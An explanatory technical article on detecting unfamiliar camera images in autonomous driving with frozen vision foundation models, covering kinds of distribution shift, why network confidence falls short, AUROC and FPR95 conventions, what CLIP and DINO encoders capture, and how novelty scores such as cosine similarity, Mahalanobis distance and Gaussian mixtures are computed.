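# Vision foundation models for detecting novelty in autonomous driving

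## What makes a driving scene unfamiliar, and to whom?

Novelty detection in autonomous driving means detecting, while a vehicle is on the road, camera images unlike those its software learned from. That software is the perception network, a neural network that turns each camera image into something a planner can use, such as a label for every pixel (road, car, pedestrian) or a box around every object. Engineers train it on thousands of labelled street images. It usually works well on streets that resemble the ones in those images, but may not on others. A novelty monitor runs alongside the network, compares each incoming image with a reference set of familiar driving images (usually the network's own training images), and flags any that differ by more than a set threshold.

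In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) built monitors that detect unfamiliar driving scenes using vision foundation models. These are networks, such as CLIP, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO, that are pretrained on large, varied data and reused for other tasks. The model's encoder, whose weights are kept fixed, turns each image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The further this vector is from those of a reference set of familiar images, the higher the image's novelty score. How well this can work depends on what "unfamiliar" means, and the literature uses the word for quite different situations.

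### One street, three changes

For a perception network trained on Cityscapes, a German city street at noon in dry weather, with parked cars, a cyclist and a traffic light, is about as ordinary as a scene can be. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) describes Cityscapes, a standard collection of street images, as covering 50 European cities by day and mostly in good weather.

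If fog falls on the street, the cars, the cyclist and the light are still there and the correct label for each pixel stays the same, but the image loses contrast and the far end of the street turns grey. This is covariate shift, in which the kinds of object stay the same but their appearance changes. Night, rain on the lens or a different camera would also cause it.

A scene shows semantic shift when it contains kinds of object absent from the reference set. For example, a network trained on the 19 Cityscapes classes cannot correctly label a cargo crate in the lane, however clear the image is, because none of those classes is a crate.

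Take the crate away and let a truck drive past with a load of traffic lights. Trucks are familiar and so are traffic lights. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, recount that Tesla's driver assistance disengaged behind such a truck, and that pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards have caused other cars to brake for nothing. Arguably the detector made no mistake in either case, since those were traffic lights and that was a stop sign. The trouble lay in the combination, and a scene whose parts are all familiar but whose combination is not is a contextual anomaly. (Terms vary here. Elhafsi and colleagues write "semantic anomaly", and some authors count odd combinations as semantic shift. The distinction is worth keeping, because a monitor that searches for unknown objects will find none on the truck.)

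Each of these labels describes a relation between the scene and a reference set, so fog would become familiar if the set included a few thousand foggy images. In *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation*, Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues (2022) removed every image with a pedestrian from the training data, which made pedestrians novel relative to that set even though they are familiar to any human driver. Their monitor ranked an image with pedestrians as more novel than one without in about 73% of pairs.

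A foundation model's encoder was very probably pretrained on images of fog and crates. That does not make them familiar in the relevant sense, because the novelty score measures only distance from the reference set. The reference set therefore has to match the perception network's training data; otherwise the score does not measure what is unfamiliar to that network.

### Why the network's own confidence is not enough

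A perception network already attaches a confidence to its answers, so one might hope to read unfamiliarity off that. The difficulty starts with how the confidence arises. The last layer gives each known class $k$ a number $f_k$, and the softmax function converts these into positive shares that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_r e^{f_r}}$$

A classifier assigns all of its probability to the classes on its list. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier that knows only cars and trucks and is shown a picture of a dog. If the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars, the classifier may label it "truck" with high confidence. Low confidence would indicate uncertainty about which of the two labels fits, not whether either does.

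There is also a theorem. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, considered networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones by zero. Such a network cuts the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region it computes a plain affine function, $f(x) = Vx + a$. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by an ever larger factor $\alpha$. Beyond some point $\alpha x$ stays in one region for good, so every class score becomes a straight line in $\alpha$:

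$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(Vx)_k + a_k$$

The gap between lines with different slopes grows without limit, so the softmax share of the line with the largest slope tends to 1. This holds for almost every direction, provided that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows. The network's confidence therefore eventually rises as the input moves further out, whereas a monitor needs it to fall.

The theorem suggests a problem for cameras but doesn't prove one. As Hein and colleagues note, it concerns inputs that move outward along a ray without limit, whereas pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proves that adding an extra class can shift confidence away from the original classes for inputs far from the data.

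De Jorge and colleagues tested segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes on ACDC, a set of real images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Compared with Cityscapes, segmentation error roughly doubled for recent designs and tripled for older ones. The networks also became less well calibrated. A network is calibrated if about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right, and calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. This error grew about fortyfold for all the networks, although it cannot exceed 1 and so must have started very small, which makes the absolute increase less dramatic than the ratio. Temperature scaling, which divides the class scores by a constant tuned on familiar images, reduced the calibration error but left it well above the level on Cityscapes.

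*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) offers some direct evidence, from 3D object detectors, that information about the input adds to what confidence alone provides. When the sensor data were corrupted, ordinary recalibration lost most of its benefit, while calibrators that also used a density measure did consistently better. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that distribution shift hurts object detectors mainly by making them miss objects, and a missed cyclist has no box and therefore no confidence score to check.

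Li and colleagues argue against building the monitor on the perception network's own features. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, showed it dogs, and found that the dogs' features largely overlapped the cats'. A distance score separated familiar from unfamiliar images hardly better than chance, because the network had never been trained to tell dogs from cats. This is the best reason to use an encoder trained separately on far more varied images. They also argue that different kinds of novelty show up in different features, and nobody knows in advance which features will matter. When they kept only the feature directions best suited to one unfamiliar dataset, detection of other datasets got worse. It is not obvious that a larger encoder would solve this problem.

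### Unfamiliar is not the same as forbidden or dangerous

A correct flag from the monitor can mean that the scene is outside the operational design domain (the stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the system is meant to operate), that it is unlike the training data, or that the system will fail on it. These are easy to confuse, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them.

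If a manufacturer permits its car to drive only on city streets in dry daylight, a foggy street is outside the operational design domain, whatever the network was trained on. If the training images included fog, the scene is familiar to the network but still forbidden. Dario and colleagues, who work on landing aircraft, found a similar mismatch when they checked a training set of 12,212 synthetic runway images, of which only about 64% fell within the intended conditions.

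The crate at noon is the opposite case. The street, weather and speed are all permitted, but the object is unlike anything in the training data. This doesn't necessarily make the system fail. It might mislabel the crate as "wall" and still stop in good time.

A network can also make mistakes on an ordinary street, such as missing a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van. That scene is permitted and familiar, so a perfect novelty monitor would not flag it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that even the training set often contains images that the trained network gets wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore warn in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that very good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety.

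### AUROC and the two versions of FPR95

Published tests usually report two numbers for a monitor, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores as more novel than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many papers score familiarity instead of novelty, which flips the sign of the score but leaves the AUROC unchanged. For whole images, FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

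A made-up example with fifteen images shows how the two can differ.

| | Novelty scores |
|---|---|
| Ten familiar images | 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.60 |
| Five unfamiliar images | 0.28, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90 |

AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each with one unfamiliar and one familiar image, in which the unfamiliar image scores higher. There are 50 such pairs here. The unfamiliar image at 0.28 scores higher than seven familiar images, those at 0.40 and 0.55 score higher than nine each, and the last two score higher than all ten. That makes 45 of the 50 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.90.

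For FPR95, the threshold has to accept at least 95% of the familiar images, which means all ten when there are only ten. The threshold is therefore 0.60. Three of the five unfamiliar images score below it, so FPR95 is also 0.60, and the monitor misses most of the unfamiliar images despite its respectable AUROC. The cause is one odd familiar image that scored 0.60. If it had scored 0.36, AUROC would have risen slightly to 0.94 and FPR95 would have dropped to 0.20.

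Some authors instead set the threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images. Here that means all five, so the threshold falls just below 0.28. They then report the share of familiar images above it, which is three in ten, or 0.30. The same monitor gets 0.60 on the same images under the other convention. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found that papers that cite one another switch between the two conventions without explicitly saying so.

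In driving research, whether the threshold is fixed on familiar or anomalous examples largely depends on the task. Keser and colleagues, who judge whole images, fix it on familiar ones, so their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images missed when 5% of familiar images are flagged. Work that marks anomalous pixels within an image fixes the threshold on those pixels instead. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark for that task, sets the threshold to catch 95% of anomalous pixels and reports the share of normal pixels flagged. Comparing an image-level FPR95 with a pixel-level one is therefore meaningless, even when both are measured on images of the same street.

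A Cityscapes image has about two million pixels, so even an FPR95 of 1% can mean about 20,000 wrongly flagged pixels per image. Pixel-level metrics also give more weight to larger objects. If a test contains one anomaly of 160,000 pixels and a distant crate of 1,600, a method can miss the crate and still catch 95% of the anomalous pixels. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions this bias against small objects and recommends scoring each connected component as well.

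### The test images, and what came before foundation models

Most of the tests use Cityscapes as the reference set and take their unfamiliar images from elsewhere:

- Lost and Found contains real hazards lying on the road, in surroundings that match Cityscapes, so that the object is the main thing that differs.
- Foggy Cityscapes is Cityscapes with synthetic fog of graded density.
- ACDC has real driving images in fog, rain, snow and at night.
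- The BRAVO synthetic sets alter Cityscapes images by computer; *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024) lists 656 images with inserted objects, 308 with light flares and 500 with raindrops on the lens.
- The Indian Driving Dataset comes from Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts, and differs from Cityscapes in both objects and appearance.
- SegmentMeIfYouCan shows real objects that rarely appear on roads, again often in unfamiliar surroundings.

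The last two are weak evidence about any particular kind of shift, because a monitor that flags an Indian street may be responding to the rickshaw, the road surface or the camera.

Monitoring the input for novelty predates vision foundation models. For years the usual tool was the autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained only on familiar images should rebuild those well and others badly, so its reconstruction error serves as a novelty score. Other groups used generative adversarial networks in much the same way, measuring how closely the generator could reproduce a new image.

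Ranjbar and colleagues trained a small network to tell every training image from every other, instead of training it to reconstruct them. They then fitted a probability distribution to the network's feature vectors and used the likelihood of a new frame under that distribution to measure its familiarity. On BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 images from American roads, they trained on clear daytime scenes and tested on the rest. AUROC was 0.76 for rain, 0.69 for dusk or dawn and 0.80 for night, compared with 0.61, 0.64 and 0.78 for an autoencoder. Part of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 came from the labels, since some images labelled "rainy" looked clear and some labelled "clear" looked wet. The network also had only the familiar images to learn its features from, and a vision foundation model replaces those features with ones learned from a broader set of images.

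## What do pretrained vision models encode, and what do they discard?

An encoder's features hold whatever helped the network do well at its training task. CLIP and DINOv2 were not trained to detect fog or crates, so whether their features change when a street becomes foggy depends on whether the training task rewarded encoding that kind of difference. These tasks vary a lot between models.

Most of these encoders are Vision Transformers. A Vision Transformer cuts the image into square patches, usually 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector, or list of numbers. It also adds an extra vector called the class token. Each layer updates every vector using information from the others. The output is one feature vector per patch, plus the class token's vector, which serves as a summary of the whole image. A system that monitors whole scenes can use this summary, but one that searches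 for small objects needs the patch vectors.

### CLIP: matching images to captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that came with it. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and training adjusts both together. Each step takes a batch of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs and computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every text $j$. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) The loss is

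$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the softmax share of image $i$'s own text among all the texts in the batch, and the second is the share of text $i$'s own image among all the images. Training pushes both towards 1. The temperature $\tau$, which training also adjusts, controls how strongly the shares favour the highest similarity.

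Suppose an image shows a wet street at dusk and its text is "Rue de la République, Lyon". The image vector has to separate this text from 32,767 others, most of them about things like pets, food and furniture, so encoding "French city street" rules out most of them. Encoding the glare on the asphalt or a small crate by the kerb helps little, because captions seldom mention such things. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in *DINOv2* that captions only approximate an image, so fine detail may never reach features trained on text. The vector probably encodes fog better, since people do write "foggy morning" under their photographs.

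Radford and colleagues altered CLIP's training images only by taking random square crops, so the model was never trained to treat a blurred or recoloured image like the original. If its features lack some information about an image, the most likely reason is that encoding it did not help match images to captions.

### DINO and its successors: matching altered views

Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, did without text. They trained DINO on ImageNet, about 1.28 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and left the category labels out. One training step goes like this:

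1. The program cuts two large crops and several small ones from a photograph. It randomly alters their colours, blurs them and applies solarization, which inverts the brightest pixels.
2. A student network processes every crop. A teacher network, with the same design but different weights, processes only the large ones.
3. At the end of each network a small extra network, the projection head, produces $K$ numbers, and a softmax turns these into shares, $P_s$ for the student and $P_t$ for the teacher.
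4. The student's weights change so that its shares for one crop move closer to the teacher's shares for a different crop of the same photograph.
5. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.

For a teacher crop $x$ and a student crop $x'$, the loss is the cross-entropy

$$H(P_t(x), P_s(x')) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_t(x)^{(k)} \log P_s(x')^{(k)}$$

which is smallest when the student's shares equal the teacher's. Both networks could reach agreement cheaply by giving the same output for every image. To prevent this, the program subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs, so that no single output dominates, and uses a low softmax temperature, so that the shares don't spread out evenly.

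DINOv2 keeps this task and adds another. The program hides some of the patches from the student but not from the teacher, and the student has to predict the teacher's output at the hidden places. This gives the patch vectors a training signal of their own. Oquab and colleagues also add a term that spreads the images of a batch apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KoLeo}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log d_i$$

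Here $d_i$ is the distance from image $i$ to its nearest neighbour among the $n$ images. The term grows when two images get almost the same vector, so it pushes their vectors apart, which is useful for a monitor. But its weight is only 0.1, and a batch mixes images of all kinds, so it probably rarely separates one street from another.

DINOv2's training set contains 142 million images, most of them retrieved from web pages because they resembled images in existing collections. About 79% come from ImageNet or were retrieved for their similarity to it. Street images make up about 2.4%: 1.43 million from Mapillary, a collection of street-level photographs, and a million each retrieved for their similarity to the driving datasets Cityscapes and KITTI.

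DINOv2 raises the image size to 518 by 518 pixels near the end of training because small objects disappear at low resolution. Shrinking an image removes some information before the encoder processes it. A Cityscapes image measures 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. If its shorter side shrinks to 224 pixels, a common input size for CLIP, a crate 40 pixels wide becomes less than 9 pixels wide and can fit inside a single patch. At 518 pixels, the crate would be about 20 pixels wide.

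In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled the recipe up from 1.1 billion to 6.7 billion parameters. They selected a varied subset of 1.689 billion images from about 17 billion public Instagram images, then added several public datasets, including Mapillary, and images retrieved for particular tasks. As training continued, the class token kept improving at classification, but after about 200,000 steps the patch vectors got worse at segmentation. They had grown more similar to the class token and less specific to their own part of the image.

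The remedy is Gram anchoring. Let $\mathbf{X}_S$ be the matrix whose rows are the student's patch vectors for one image, each scaled to length 1. The product $\mathbf{X}_S\mathbf{X}_S^\top$ is then a table of the cosine similarities between every two patches. Let $\mathbf{X}_G$ be the same matrix from an earlier version of the network, saved when its patch vectors were still good. The added loss is the squared difference between the two tables:

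$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\| \mathbf{X}_S\mathbf{X}_S^\top - \mathbf{X}_G\mathbf{X}_G^\top \right\|_F^2$$

This loss lets the patch vectors change as long as the similarities between them hold. Siméoni and colleagues added it only after a million training steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. It might help keep the patches showing a crate on the road distinct from those showing the asphalt around it.

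### Grounding DINO: finding what the words name

The "DINO" in Grounding DINO is an object detector that shares only its name with the self-supervised models above. *Grounding DINO* (2023) describes a network that takes an image and some text and draws boxes around the objects named in the text. A Swin Transformer encodes the image as feature maps at several scales, and BERT, a language model, encodes the text. The network proposes 900 candidate boxes. Training matches candidates to the true boxes so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, then penalises wrong pairings of box and word, errors in the box coordinates and poor overlap with the true boxes.

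Grounding DINO's training images need boxes tied to words, which is much richer supervision than a caption for the whole picture. Its features have to encode where an object is and how large it is. But training rewards a correct box around a car equally in fog and in sunshine, so it presumably does little to make the features encode the fog itself. Keser and colleagues compared CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO as monitors, using only the image encoders and no text inputs.

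### Seen by the encoder, seen by the driving system

The argument for using a pretrained encoder is that it learned from hundreds of millions of varied images, so it had to distinguish far more than a network trained only on Cityscapes. Keser and colleagues argue that ordinary networks and autoencoders trained on limited data don't produce features rich enough to model what familiar driving images look like.

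Caron and colleagues stored DINO's features for labelled ImageNet photographs, then classified each new photograph by a vote among the stored images with the closest features. This got 78.3% right, although the encoder was trained without labels. The result suggests that images close together in these feature spaces tend to show the same kind of thing, at least for photographs like those DINO was trained on.

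An object can be "known" because it appeared in the encoder's pretraining data or because it appears in the reference set. DINOv2's training data included millions of street images, so it may well have included rickshaws, roadworks and snow, none of which a Cityscapes network has to recognise. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi, 2024) defines what is normal by the reference set alone. Pretraining still affects how finely the encoder can distinguish scenes. An encoder trained on images of rickshaws is more likely to give a rickshaw a vector distinct from those of cars, which makes the rickshaw easier to detect as novel.

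An object absent from both the pretraining data and the driving data is a concern, because the encoder still produces a vector for it and nothing in the training guarantees that this vector will lie far from those of ordinary street scenes. Li and colleagues' experiment, in which a network placed dogs among cats, shows how this could go wrong, although that network was much smaller and more narrowly trained than these encoders.

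Cappio Borlino and colleagues warn that adapting the encoder to driving by training it further on the reference set can introduce a bias that makes unfamiliar categories harder to recognise. Keeping the weights frozen is therefore a sensible default, although further training worked better in some situations in their benchmark.

### What invariance removes

In DINO's training, the student may receive a blurred crop while the teacher receives a sharp one, and the loss is lowest when their outputs agree. If training succeeded completely, blur would not change the output, so no score computed from that output could detect it. Fog also softens edges, lowers contrast and washes out colours, so an encoder trained this way might produce nearly the same output for a foggy street as for a clear one.

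The damage is likely to be smaller than that, for three reasons. The training loss applies to the output of the projection head, but users of DINO take the features from just before the head, and these can contain information that the head discards. Fog also differs from the training alterations because it thickens with distance, whereas a colour change affects a whole crop at once, so an encoder can be insensitive to colour changes and still respond to fog. For DINOv2, training to predict hidden patches probably encourages the encoder to keep some of the detail that the matching task would discard.

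An experiment on blur supports the milder view. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) generated images from the features of blurred photographs, using either DINOv2 or CLIP as the encoder. With DINOv2, image quality improved sharply as the blur decreased, so the features must have changed with it. But in some examples a plane kept its size and position at every level of blur, so part of the content stayed stable. The test used patch vectors and everyday photographs, so it doesn't show how far fog moves the summary vector of a street image.

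When the novelty is small, training on crops may discard more information about it than training on blurred images. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) lists DINO's default small crops as covering 5% to 32% of the image, and the student is trained to match the teacher's summary of a large crop from each small one. The student can predict from a piece of façade that the scene is a daytime street in a European city, but not that a crate lies in the lane. Training therefore favors a class token that describes what most crops share, which can leave out a single small object.

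A monitor does need some invariance, since one that reacted to every passing cloud would be useless. Ideally, its features would ignore changes that the driving system can handle and respond to those it can't. But DINO's alterations were chosen to produce good features for classification, without any particular driving system in mind.

### Image pairs that CLIP embeds alike

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for CLIP's blind spots by searching ImageNet and a large web collection for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. The researchers inspected the pairs by eye and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly, while most of the chatbots tested, many of which use CLIP as their encoder, did worse than guessing.

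To test whether larger models would fix this, they sorted the differences into nine patterns of 15 pairs each and had ten CLIP-type models match the two images in each pair to two descriptions. A pair counted as correct only if both matches were right, so guessing each match independently would score 25% on average.

| Pattern | Lowest of ten models | Highest of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| State and condition | 20% | 73% |
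| Colour and appearance | 20% | 67% |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 13% | 53% |
| Structural and physical characteristics | 13% | 47% |
| Quantity and count | 7% | 40% |
| Position and relations | 7% | 33% |
| Presence of specific features | 7% | 27% |
| Orientation and direction | 0% | 27% |
| Text | 7% | 27% |

Larger models and more data helped only with the top two patterns. This fits the guess about captions, which suggests that in driving, CLIP's features have a fair chance of capturing a change in the look of the whole scene but are unlikely to capture an added detail. Each pattern has only 15 pairs, so one pair accounts for almost 7 percentage points and small differences between rows aren't meaningful.

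The search also used DINOv2 as the reference, so it could not find pairs that DINOv2 confuses. Because the researchers selected the pairs for being confusing, the results don't show how common such pairs are. A monitor may still be able to detect a novel image whose similarity to a familiar one is 0.95. Street images resemble one another, and if the familiar ones all have similarities of at least 0.98 to each other, 0.95 is unusually low.

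### Newer encoders, and information a score cannot reach

Tests on other encoders mostly use linear probes. A linear probe is a single layer trained on the frozen features to predict one property. If it succeeds, the features contain that property in an easily readable form. *GeoDANO* (2025) reports that probes on DINOv2, as well as on SigLIP (a relative of CLIP) and other encoders, recognised most shapes well but failed to recognise the angle between two lines.

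Where something appears in an image can also affect how well an encoder captures it. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) mapped the errors of several encoders over a 64-by-64 grid and found regions where accuracy was consistently low. Many of these regions persisted after further training with a language model. One encoder with 400 million parameters did worse than a version with 300 million because it had extra blind spots at the top and bottom edges. If street images show a similar pattern, a monitor's chance of registering an object could depend on where it appears in the frame.

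An encoder's training task affects what it picks up. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) broke feature vectors down into separate components. Some components specific to DINOv2 responded to depth, perspective and geometry, while some specific to SigLIP responded to both a thing and its written name. According to *RADIO1D* (2026), DINOv3's features follow the outlines of objects cleanly but do worse than SigLIP2's at reading text. On the road, DINO models could therefore be better at registering an unusual object, and SigLIP models at registering the words on an unusual sign.

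*Sophon* (2026) reports that probes on DINOv2 and SigLIP recovered spatial direction, such as left or right, with about 85% accuracy, as good as CLIP's best. The information was concentrated in the middle layers, so a monitor that uses the last layer's output may miss some of it.

A novelty score may miss a difference that a probe detects perfectly. A probe learns from labelled examples which direction in the feature space to use, while a score based on overall similarity does not. Suppose two images have feature vectors of length 1 that are identical except in one coordinate, which is 0.1 for the first image and −0.1 for the second. A probe can separate them every time using that coordinate, but their cosine similarity is $0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$, so a similarity score would rate them as nearly the same.

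*Align or Fail* (Nguyen, Zendel and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem on real street images. It tests different image encoders in a segmentation system that outlines regions and names them by comparing their features with CLIP's text vectors. On Cityscapes, panoptic quality (a 0–100 score that combines how well regions are outlined with how often they are found and named correctly) was 40.9 with the original encoder, 41.8 with DINOv2 and only 19.2 with DINOv3, even though DINOv3 had done best on the data the system was trained on. On a set of everyday scenes, a probe recovered much of the class information in DINOv3's features that the CLIP comparison had missed, and a small adjustment to the encoder restored most of the lost quality on street images. A novelty score uses features differently, so monitors may not show the same drop. But the result does mean that a newer encoder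 with better benchmark results can't replace an older one without testing the whole monitor again.

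## How is a novelty score computed from the features?

A second, much smaller program computes the novelty score from the encoder's feature vector. It models where the vectors of familiar images lie and measures how poorly a new vector fits. Most methods for doing this predate vision foundation models. They differ mainly in the shape they assume the familiar vectors form, and a method that assumes the wrong shape can give a very odd image a low novelty score.

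### The procedure

1. Choose the reference set, for example the 2,975 training images of Cityscapes.
2. Pass every reference image through the frozen encoder to get one feature vector per image. CLIP and the DINO models supply a summary vector directly. For Grounding DINO, Keser and colleagues join the features from the last three layers of the image encoder and flatten them into one vector.
3. Divide each vector by its length, so that every vector has length 1 and only its direction matters.
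4. Fit a model to these vectors. For the simplest score this just means averaging them, and for the most elaborate it means training another neural network.
5. When a new image arrives, encode and normalise it in exactly the same way, then compute its score from the fitted model.
6. Flag the image if the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold on familiar images that they kept out of step 4, because a model usually fits the images it has already seen better than new ones of the same kind.

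Only the last two steps run in the vehicle.

Normalising the features (step 3) can decide whether a score works at all. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) measured distances between the features of an ImageNet classifier with and without normalisation. At the usual 95% threshold, the monitor passed about 99% of unfamiliar images as familiar without normalisation and 38% with it. The familiar images had longer feature vectors than the unfamiliar ones, and two long vectors can lie far apart even when they point in similar directions.

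Normalising discards the vector's length, which was a clue to novelty in that classifier. Length is probably a weaker clue with a foundation model, since nobody trained its encoder specifically to recognise the reference images.

In the formulas below, $f$ is the normalised vector of a new image, $f_1, \dots, f_n$ are the normalised vectors of the reference images, and $d$ is the number of features. Keser and colleagues score familiarity, so these formulas reverse the sign where necessary so that a higher score means a more novel image.

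### Similarity to the reference images

The most direct approach is to compare the new image with every reference image and average the cosine similarities:

$$S_{\text{avg}}(f) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(f, f_i)$$

The work grows in proportion to the number of reference images. To avoid this, Keser and colleagues also compute the mean vector $\bar f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i$ once in advance and compare the new image only with that:

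$$S_{\text{mean}}(f) = -\cos(f, \bar f)$$

They present the second score as a cheaper variant of the first, but for normalised vectors the two are practically the same thing. The cosine of two vectors of length 1 is their dot product, and an average of dot products equals the dot product with the average:

$$S_{\text{avg}}(f) = -f\cdot\bar f = -\|\bar f\|\cos(f,\bar f) = \|\bar f\|\,S_{\text{mean}}(f)$$

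The factor $\|\bar f\|$ is the same for every new image, so both scores rank images in the same order. However, Keser and colleagues get different results for the two scores on some datasets, presumably because they averaged some vectors before normalising them.

Both scores work well when the familiar vectors form one compact group around a single direction. Neither score accounts for how widely the group spreads or whether the spread varies by direction.

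### Gaussians and mixtures of Gaussians

The Mahalanobis distance takes the spread into account. It measures how far an image lies from the mean $\mu$ of the reference vectors, relative to how much those vectors themselves vary:

$$M(f)^2 = (f-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a $d \times d$ table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The squared distance is about 1.05 for an image at $(1, 1)$ and 20 for one at $(1, -1)$. The second distance is larger because the features depart from their usual pattern, even though both points are the same Euclidean distance from the mean.

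Ranking images by this distance is the same as ranking them by their density under a single Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution, whose contours in many dimensions are ellipsoids. A Gaussian mixture adds up several of them:

$$p(f) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(f \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k), \qquad S_{\text{mix}}(f) = -\log p(f)$$

Each component $k$ has its own mean and covariance, and the weights $\pi_k$ add up to 1. The expectation-maximization algorithm fits these parameters by repeating two steps until the fit stops improving. It first splits the credit for each reference image among the components, then recomputes each component's weight, mean and covariance from the images, weighted by its share of the credit for each.

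### A reference set of day and dusk

An example with two features shows why the extra components can be worth having. Half of the reference images show streets by day and have vectors close to $(1, 0)$. The other half show streets at dusk and have vectors close to $(0, 1)$. A new image has the vector $(0.71, 0.71)$, midway between the two directions.

The mean of the reference vectors is about $(0.5, 0.5)$. The new image's vector points in the same direction, so its cosine similarity to the mean is 1, the highest possible value. An ordinary day image has a similarity of only 0.71. This score therefore rates the new image as maximally typical, even though it resembles nothing in the reference set.

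Now take a mixture of two equal Gaussians centred on $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both directions. The peak density of each is $1/(2\pi \cdot 0.1^2) \approx 15.9$. The new image is at a squared distance of $0.29^2 + 0.71^2 \approx 0.586$ from both centres, so

$$p(f) = 2 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 15.9 \cdot e^{-0.586/(2 \cdot 0.01)} \approx 15.9 \cdot e^{-29.3} \approx 3 \times 10^{-12}$$

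and $\log p(f) \approx -26.5$. At the centre of the day cluster the density is $\tfrac12 \cdot 15.9 \approx 8$, with a logarithm of 2.1. The mixture therefore rates the midway image as extremely novel.

The table adds a third image, which is as far from the day cluster as the midway image but on the opposite side from dusk.

| Image | Vector | Average similarity | Similarity to mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance, one Gaussian | Log-density, two Gaussians |
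|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day image | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Midway image | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 8.6 | −26.5 |
| Image off to one side | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 52.0 | −27.2 |

Similarity to the mean does detect the image off to one side. A single Gaussian gives the midway image a moderately high distance, but only because normalising moved it outward from the straight line between the clusters. At $(0.5, 0.5)$, the midpoint of that line, the distance would be zero.

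The mixture shows only that the reference set has a gap around the midway image, not whether the image warrants an alarm. The image might show a street in the late afternoon, which the perception network handles well, or a street under thick smoke.

### Too few images for so many features

Real encoders produce hundreds of features or more, and the number of entries in a covariance matrix grows with the square of that number. With $d$ features, one Gaussian has $d$ parameters for the mean and $d(d+1)/2$ for the covariance, since the table is symmetric. For $d = 1{,}024$ that makes

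$$1{,}024 + \frac{1{,}024 \cdot 1{,}025}{2} = 525{,}824$$

parameters, and Cityscapes has 2,975 training images from which to estimate them.

The Mahalanobis distance can still be computed with one Gaussian, but the result is unreliable. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, random matrix theory predicts that a covariance estimated from 2,975 images would have variances from about 0.17 to 2.5. The Mahalanobis distance divides squared deviations by these variances, so sampling noise alone would exaggerate them almost sixfold in some directions.

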